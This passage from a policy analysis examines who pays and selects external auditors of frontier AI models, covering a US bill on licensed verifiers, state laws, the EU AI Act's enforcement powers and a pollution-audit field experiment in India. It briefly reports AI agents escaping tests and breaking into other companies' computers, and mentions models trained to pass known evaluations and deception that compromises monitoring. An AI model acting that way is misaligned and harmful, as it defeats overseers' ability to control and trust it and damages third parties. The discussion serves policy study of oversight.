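An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is one of the bill's better ideas, because it gives an IVO a selfish reason to put its criticisms in writing.

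The bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since a company with a few million dollars in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But under the bill, a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence and reputation.

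### Between a fine and an emergency order

A fine of $1 million a day is about 2.6 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue at its February 2026 rate. That is enough to discourage a company from ignoring a deadline, but it may not make the company delay an important launch.

It's also doubtful that the fine would apply to a developer that ignored an IVO's advice. The bill penalises a developer for failing to hire an IVO, grant access or file and publish the required reports. It doesn't directly penalise a failure to make the recommended fixes, though the under secretary would have to write rules on when developers must make them. A developer could perhaps publish an IVO's finding that its safeguards were inadequate and leave them unchanged.

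If the danger became imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and could take effect without warning. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, with a new finding for each renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison. An IVO that found an imminent danger would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

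These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A public procedure with deadlines and a right to a hearing would be an improvement on the past year, when the federal government used export controls and private requests to influence who could use or test new models. But officials could still use other powers to restrict a model if they gave a different reason.

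The bill's main weakness is that it offers little between fines for poor paperwork and orders for imminent disasters. An official who believes a safeguard is inadequate but can't show that disaster is imminent could do little except publish the criticism. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and strongly supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close known safety gaps earlier.

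### A licensing office without a budget

The bill would create the under secretary's post without funding it. Large developers would pay a registration fee, which could cover only the cost of the register. Congress would have to fund everything else separately, including the review of licence applications and incident reports. The longer draft from which the bill grew would have provided $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for a different body, CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could have used that money to hire more people who understand the technology.

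A shortage of staff could stop the IVO system from starting. The duty to hire an IVO takes effect a year after the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so it will never take effect if nobody gets a licence.

Even if everything went smoothly, the under secretary could take six months to write the rules, developers could take another year to hire an IVO, and the first report could come six months after that. A developer that releases a new model every two months could release about twelve in those two years.

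The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and has made little visible progress since. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that it had gone to two House committees and no further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

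After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, had less reason to compromise. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revision would also expand independent verification and set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

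*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text a week after publishing her outline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

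Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The July text is therefore a better guide to what the sponsors could agree on than to what the law will be. Trahan's proposed power to order corrections would fill the bill's largest gap, but the new office she proposes would still need a budget.

### What Illinois and California chose

Illinois has gone further than any other state. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers comply with the law's safeguards for frontier models. The developer would presumably hire and pay the auditor, as in the federal bill's annual audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the law, which suggests they find such audits acceptable. Companies also have less to fear from a check against known safeguards than from an outsider's opinion on whether their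 models are safe enough.

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would have approved private assessors, and developers could have volunteered for certification in return for some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The state would have encouraged participation with legal protection instead of cash. A certificate that helps a company in court is worth a lot of money, so companies would have had an even stronger reason to look for an assessor that gave certificates easily. H.R. 9363, the separate bill on CAISI, offers companies a say over publication to encourage cooperation, while H.R. 9925 compels them to take part and gives the legal protection to the assessor.

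AB 1405, another California proposal from 2025, would have required auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report their misconduct. Companies could still have chosen and paid their auditors. A register is cheap and might expose a dishonest auditor after several complaints, but the people best placed to notice a lenient audit usually work for the company that benefited from it.

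California enacted SB 53, a transparency law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from models above the federal bill's computing threshold. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but doesn't require outside audits.

SB 53 also requires a group of officials and experts to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and fair AI. The law included no money for the cluster when the governor signed it in September 2025, and the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. The law does not tie the cluster to developers' safety duties. Its transparency requirements apply whether or not CalCompute is funded, and it does not offer developers computing time in exchange for opening their models to testers.

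CalCompute could still strengthen oversight if it gave independent researchers enough computing time to test models without a developer's help. That would address part of the dependence that Adan and colleagues found among African evaluation teams. It wouldn't help with unreleased models, because researchers need the developer's permission to run them no matter how much computing power they have.

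The federal bill would override much of this state legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is meant to override. The July text would override them as soon as the bill became law but give developers another year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits, so developers could face less regulation during that year than before.

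Trahan's November outline would override only weaker state laws. Even under the July text, states could set rules for their own purchases, so a state that wanted stricter outside testing could require it of its suppliers.

### How much confidence an audit can provide

Laws often call for an "independent audit" without specifying how thorough it must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how thorough an audit is. Higher levels require more time and access, and give auditors more ways to discover that a company has misled them.

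| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, training logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
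| 3: High | Several years | All models, staff and safety-related communications | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second level soon for the most advanced ones. The top two levels were not yet practical when the paper was published in January 2026. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could win such contracts, so they could benefit from demand for audits, though the paper states openly how little today's audits can establish.

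H.R. 9925 would give an IVO the access it needs for the second level and some of the access it needs for the third. But the paper says the third level also requires funding from someone other than the company being examined. An IVO paid by the developer it examines therefore could not reach that level, no matter how many documents it saw.

The small number of customers is also a problem. Other professions commonly treat it as a warning sign when a single client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If every client paid the same amount, an IVO would need at least seven to keep each one below 15 per cent. If only five companies reached the top tier, an IVO that served all of them would still earn 20 per cent of its fees from each.

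An assessor could reduce this dependence by taking on smaller AI companies as clients or doing other kinds of work. But the easiest work to sell would probably be advice to AI developers, which would create a different conflict of interest. The paper therefore proposes keeping auditing strictly separate from consulting.

Qualified people are scarce too. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models. Many of the best-qualified experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning such shares but letting other experts contribute if they disclose their holdings. That's a sensible compromise while the field is small, though an expert with a large holding could still influence the most important part of the audit.

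### Would competing assessors raise standards?

Fathom argues that because AI changes faster than any law, Congress should set the goal and let licensed verifiers compete to find the best ways of testing for it. This is a good argument against putting one list of tests into a statute. A government laboratory with a monopoly on testing might keep using a test that models had learned to pass, while a rival firm would have a reason to point out the problem.

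But firms compete to please whoever chooses them, and the bill allows IVOs to compete by being more thorough or by being faster and less demanding. A developer might value an IVO that finds dangerous faults early, especially if it fears lawsuits or a public scandal. It might also prefer one that asks fewer questions and finishes before launch.

An IVO has a financial reason to be strict only if it would expect to lose more money by being lenient. Suppose it has three clients that each pay $3 million a year, and a strict report makes one of them 40 percentage points more likely to leave. Being strict then costs the firm an expected $1.2 million in the following year. Being lenient puts its licence, and with it all $9 million of its annual income, at risk. The expected loss from leniency is larger only if the chance of losing the licence for it is above about 13 per cent.

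These figures are invented, but they show why the licensing office needs money. To keep the chance of detection at 13 per cent, officials would have to re-examine one report in seven or eight and recognise every lenient one. If they checked one in fifty, the firm would earn more by being lenient. Deterring an IVO with only one client would require a 40 per cent chance of detection, because it would have less other income to lose.

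Congress could reduce the temptation without ending competition by fixing an IVO's appointment at three years, requiring the under secretary's approval for an early dismissal, and making each departing IVO explain any disagreement to its successor. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. These measures would cost much less than the assessments, but unlike the assessments they would need public money or a wider fee.

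### Direct payment, a common pool or public money

Direct payment is the easiest arrangement to start, because the company already knows its systems and can sign a contract quickly. But the assessor will still hope to be hired again, and a ban on payment by results doesn't change that.

A levy would also make developers pay, but the money would go into a pool and someone other than the developer would assign the assessors. Cost is no reason to let developers choose their own assessors instead. If five companies each needed a $5 million assessment every year, the total would be $25 million a year. Anthropic's $5 million would have been less than 0.04 per cent of its annualised revenue in February 2026. Even a company that only just met the bill's revenue test for the top tier, about $1.7 billion a year, would pay 0.3 per cent of its revenue.

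The pool's administrator would have a lot of power, and it might favour familiar firms or give in to the companies that fund it. Assessors with guaranteed assignments might also become slow or complacent. These problems seem manageable if the administrator has to publish its reasons and review each assessor's past work. The field experiment with pollution auditors in India gives some support to pooled payment, though an audit of factory smoke is much easier to check than an assessment of a frontier model.

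Paying assessors with public money would remove their financial tie to developers but create one to politicians, because Congress would have to approve the money every year. The same $25 million would be about two and a half times CAISI's annual budget.

Public money is better suited to tests that use classified information. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act goes furthest toward public testing, as it would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release.

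*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This might work well for ordinary accidents. In a catastrophe, though, an insurer loses no more than its policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for tests of dangers that could cause far more damage than that. The paper calls for urgent research into all these arrangements but doesn't endorse any of them.

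For routine assessments of the largest developers, a levy looks better than the other two options. It makes the companies pay without letting them choose their assessors, and it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. H.R. 9925 contains a fee to cover the register, which Congress could extend to licensing and assessments. The main obstacle would be political, because companies that have accepted audits by firms they choose may fight harder against assessors they can't replace.

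### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers have promised some outside scrutiny without waiting for Congress. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. An embedded evaluator can notice things that never reach a formal report, such as a safety team losing an argument about a deadline. METR's three weeks at Anthropic suggest that even a short stay can uncover faults the company had missed.

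Later that month the two men joined Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia in signing an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors. It does not rule out regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

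Under the accord, a willing company might show its auditor more than a law would require. But a company could also pick an undemanding auditor, limit the visit to a few weeks or decline to renew the contract. It could advertise even an assessment at the lowest of the four assurance levels simply as an external audit.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, assessors whose access and time seem adequate today will need more of both next year, when a company may be least willing to grant them.

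Developers could make their promises more credible now, without a new law, by putting some of the FRONTIER Act's terms into their contracts with evaluators. A contract could guarantee access to unredacted records, require findings to go to the company and the government at the same time, and prevent the company from dismissing the evaluator over an unwelcome report. Outsiders could then see which companies were willing to give up some control.

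## The EU AI Act: legal powers with contracted evaluators

The European Union has written into law much of what AISI gets only by invitation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand access to a frontier model, test it, order changes and fine the developer. The Commission's AI Office does this work and hires outside specialists, paid from the EU budget. By December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power, asking questions.

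### From a question to a fine

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Developers must document all of these models. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, its developer must also evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

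These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when all the powers below began to apply. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have a longer transition period, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so a model's release date affects what the Commission can demand.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
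|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; a demand to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
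| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, or refusing information, access or a required measure |

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must consult the Board, a committee of national representatives, before it evaluates a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fine.

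Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer correct a weak safeguard before a disaster is imminent, a power that H.R. 9925 does not provide. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the law.

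The maximum fine is less severe for a fast-growing company, because the Act calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic's 2025 sales were $5 billion, its annualised rate that August, the maximum would be $150 million, or about four days of revenue at its February 2026 rate. An order to withdraw a model from the whole EU would probably worry the company more.

### What an evaluator can demand

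Under the procedural regulation, which has applied since 10 August 2026, the Commission can request a model's source code and weights, and access to the computers that host it. Evaluators can inspect and alter the state of the system while they use it. Their access may include everything the developer's employees have. The Future of Life Institute had welcomed this provision in the draft. But the Commission has to request each kind of access in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

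The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record the tests. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts might train its next model to handle them, and the test would then measure little except how well the model had been prepared for it. AISI and CAISI could ask for the same protection, but they have no power to require it.

Experts who test for the Commission must know the field and be independent of AI developers. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has hired the expert before, presumably because a regular contractor might depend too much on the Commission. Each expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

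This test has two gaps. The Commission must take recent contracts into account, but the regulation doesn't list any that would disqualify an expert. It also sets no cooling-off period after an evaluation, so an expert could evaluate a company and accept work from it the following month. Some flexibility on past contracts makes sense, because a strict ban would exclude many of the few people qualified to do this work. Flexibility on future contracts is harder to justify, because a one-year ban on working for the company just tested would leave the expert free to work for everyone else.

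A developer can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### Nine million euros in six lots

In May 2025 the AI Office issued a tender for technical help with these tasks, worth €9 million according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, part of the EU budget, and that bids closed on 25 August 2025.

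The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five of them each cover one kind of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. The sixth covers the software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

For each of the five dangers, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a disaster might happen and what level of model ability should cause alarm. They write new tests that only the Commission may see, fit existing public tests into the same scheme and draft a standard reporting template. The AI Office can also order red teaming, or studies that compare people working with and without a model. It also receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

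The research organisation FAR.AI leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The work lasts three years. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

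The tender offers little money for the work required. If the six lots were of equal size and all lasted three years, each would bring in €500,000 a year. Split equally among the six organisations on FAR.AI's lot, that is about €83,000 each a year, which might not pay for one experienced specialist. On the same assumption, the whole tender is worth about €3 million a year, roughly 4% of AISI's budget. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission also has its own staff, but the contractors will clearly need other income.

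Some of that income may come from AI developers. SecureBio, for instance, evaluated OpenAI's ChatGPT agent for biological risks in 2025. The tender notice doesn't set out conflict-of-interest rules, but the EU usually puts those in the longer tender specifications. A firm that tests models for both developers and the Commission learns a great deal about how models behave, which makes it more useful to the Commission, but it also has a financial reason to be lenient with its clients.

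### How a contractor's test could lead to a fine

Suppose FAR.AI's group writes a test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and agrees with the AI Office on the score that should cause alarm. The AI Office uses Article 91 to ask a developer for its own results and finds them insufficient. It consults the Board, then uses Article 92 to demand a version of the model without safeguards. Its own staff could run the test, or the Commission could appoint outside experts to run it.

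If the model scores above the threshold, the Commission can demand better safeguards under Article 93. If the developer refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, before the Commission decides on a fine.

The contractors may need a further appointment before they can run the test themselves. The procedural regulation lets the Commission choose experts from a list after a public call, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use a procedure in the EU's financial rules, presumably a tender. The €9 million tender came before that regulation, so it's unclear whether winning one of its lots is enough to run the test.

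In this example the contractors help set the threshold as well as write the test, so they are partly standard-setters. A developer facing a fine would probably challenge both. It might argue that the threshold was arbitrary, that the testers had worked for a rival, or that a high score in a laboratory doesn't mean a real person could grow the virus. The AI Office could prepare by asking a group outside the contract to repeat any test that might lead to a penalty.

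Defending a secret test can also make it less secret. The Commission can withhold its internal documents, but the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the unredacted file, which they must not show to the company. If the file contains the test questions, more people will have read them by the end of the case, and the Commission may want new ones.

### The scientific panel

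On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them (the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities, according to the Commission. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries.

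The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model that can prompt an evaluation. A simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, must support it. The AI Office can ask for more information, and then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It may close the alert without doing anything, so the panel can't force an investigation. Members who want documents from a developer need the support of 20 colleagues, and the AI Office can refuse the request.

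Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but apparently without a fee. This makes them less likely to raise alarms for money, but it also means that the most independent part of their job competes with their paid work.

Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Members serve as individuals, and the rule mentions only the expert's own contracts, so it is unclear how far an employer's contracts count. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI.

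Adam Gleave, another member, co-founded FAR.AI. He could be asked to advise on an alert that relied on a threshold his organisation had helped to set. This breaks no obvious rule, since the test concerns independence from developers, and the panel's secretariat has to manage conflicts as they arise. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, also on the panel, helped to draft the Code of Practice against which the Commission judges many developers. As with the Alignment Project's advisers, the field is too small for the Commission to find 60 experts without such connections, but it could still keep members out of decisions about their own work.

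### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

Developers also have to arrange some outside testing themselves. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it in 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

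Under the safety chapter, a developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

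The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by demanding rare qualifications or offering poor terms. The AI Office could reduce this risk by keeping a public list of available evaluators. A developer that claimed it had found no evaluator would then have to explain why nobody on the list was suitable.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue evaluators who follow set rules, and they can normally delay publication of findings by at most 30 working days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues wanted in the United States. OpenAI's published terms for testers, by comparison, set no time limit on its power to withhold approval.

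Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's wording is weaker than that. It requires adversarial testing, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The firm duty to use outsiders comes from the code, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that thorough internal tests are enough.

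Taxpayers fund the Commission's evaluators, while developers will usually have to pay for the ones that the code requires.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who selects? | What access? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, before release | Usually the developer | The developer | What the developer considers adequate, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny | Depends largely on the contract |
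| AI Office tender | The EU budget | The Commission | Whatever the Commission arranges | The Commission, which keeps the new tests private |
| Independent experts under Article 92 | Presumably the Commission | The Commission | Potentially everything an employee has | The Commission; experts must keep secrets |
| Scientific panel | The Commission, for tasks it requests | The Commission | Documents that the AI Office agrees to share | The Commission publishes opinions, without trade secrets |

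The EU could recover its costs from developers. It already charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act sets no such fee for model developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he was well placed to know when the requests arrived.

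According to Mondaq, some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", although lawyers usually describe these requests as binding. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, requires developers to supply what the Commission asks for. The title therefore leaves some doubt about whether a company could have declined to answer. Virkkunen said the largest companies replied.

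The Commission soon faced a harder case, the agents' break-ins that summer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their advanced models under control and warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

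OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. On 6 November, the Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen confirmed that both had reported incidents to the Office as the law requires. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

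In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies to begin that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. It had not announced a fine, a finding that either company broke the law, or an evaluation under Article 92.

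This is not especially slow for a regulator four months into its powers. Some developers may already have hired testers or improved their contracts because of the questions about outside evaluation, but none has publicly described doing so. The Commission could check by comparing the companies' August answers with what they do for their next models.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

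The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

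The official's reading makes practical sense, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers is operating outside the laboratory, even if its developer didn't intend it to. But "real-world conditions" normally describes a test that someone planned to run outside a laboratory, and a court might not extend the phrase to an accident. OpenAI could also point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The exemption would help a developer less if the model was already on sale when it escaped.

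Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, a developer with an unreleased model could argue that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission may then have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation, as AISI does.

### Models from abroad, scarce staff and secret results

The Commission's powers, like a British sales ban, would do little about a model that its developer offers only to American partners, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1. Even if a company sells its model in Europe, the US government could forbid it to hand over the weights. The company would then have to break either American export law or the AI Act. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so an order to recall an American model could quickly lead to a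 trade dispute.

The Commission is building its own secure test facilities and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need these facilities before it can safely hold a frontier model's weights, which would be a valuable target for spies. It will also need people to do the testing. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many fund research, promote European AI or write guidance. The few who can test a model will be busy, with 30 companies' answers to read and two possible investigations to run.

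Contractors help with this shortage, but the Commission still needs staff who can check their work and defend the results when a developer's experts challenge them. The contracts also last only three years. If the AI Office hasn't learned to run and update the tests by then, it will have to rehire the same firms, and they can demand better terms because they know it depends on them.

The public may learn little from this work. Experts have to protect developers' secrets, and the procedural regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation. Like CAISI, the Commission could keep sensitive details secret but still name each model it tested and say what the developer had to change. It could do this without waiting for a fine, which it can impose up to five years after the conduct, or up to ten if its investigative steps extend the deadline. By then the developer would have replaced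 the model many times.

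## Evidence from other industries on who pays the inspector

AI oversight is too new for anyone to have measured whether assessors report more honestly when the developer neither chooses nor pays them, but older industries have relied on paid inspectors for decades. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how about half of the factories in a study got their pollution auditors and left the other half alone. American drug companies have paid fees to their regulator since 1992, and companies that sell bonds often pay for their own credit ratings.

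### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories. In 1996, in response to complaints that the board's inspections were not working, the state's High Court required the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit as well. The factories in the study had to hire and pay a private firm to do the audit. The firm's auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, take samples of waste water and chimney smoke, and send the results to the factory and the board.

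The scheme had safeguards that resemble several proposals for AI assessors. The board recertified each audit team every two years and could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

The prices suggest that many auditors did not do the work. Factories that reported a payment spent an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that 10,000 rupees could buy a report. An auditor could hardly have taken all the samples at that price, and presumably made up some of the readings. The board did not trust the reports and treated them mostly as a formality.

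### What the researchers changed

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor. Most of them made textiles. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

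- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers raised this money for the study, so the factories did not pay the auditors.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They came unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this class themselves, so they had no customers among them to protect.
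- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some factories that were still under the old system. These checks did not affect anyone's pay. They allowed the researchers to compare what auditors reported with what factories under both systems actually emitted.

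### More honest reports and less pollution

The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a factory to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
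|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

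About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

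The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

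Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. They explain in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) that they valued the cleaner air and water using pollution charges in China and Colombia, and that they could not rule out a net benefit of zero.

### Why payment alone can't take the credit

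The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more honest the auditors would have been if only the source of their pay had changed.

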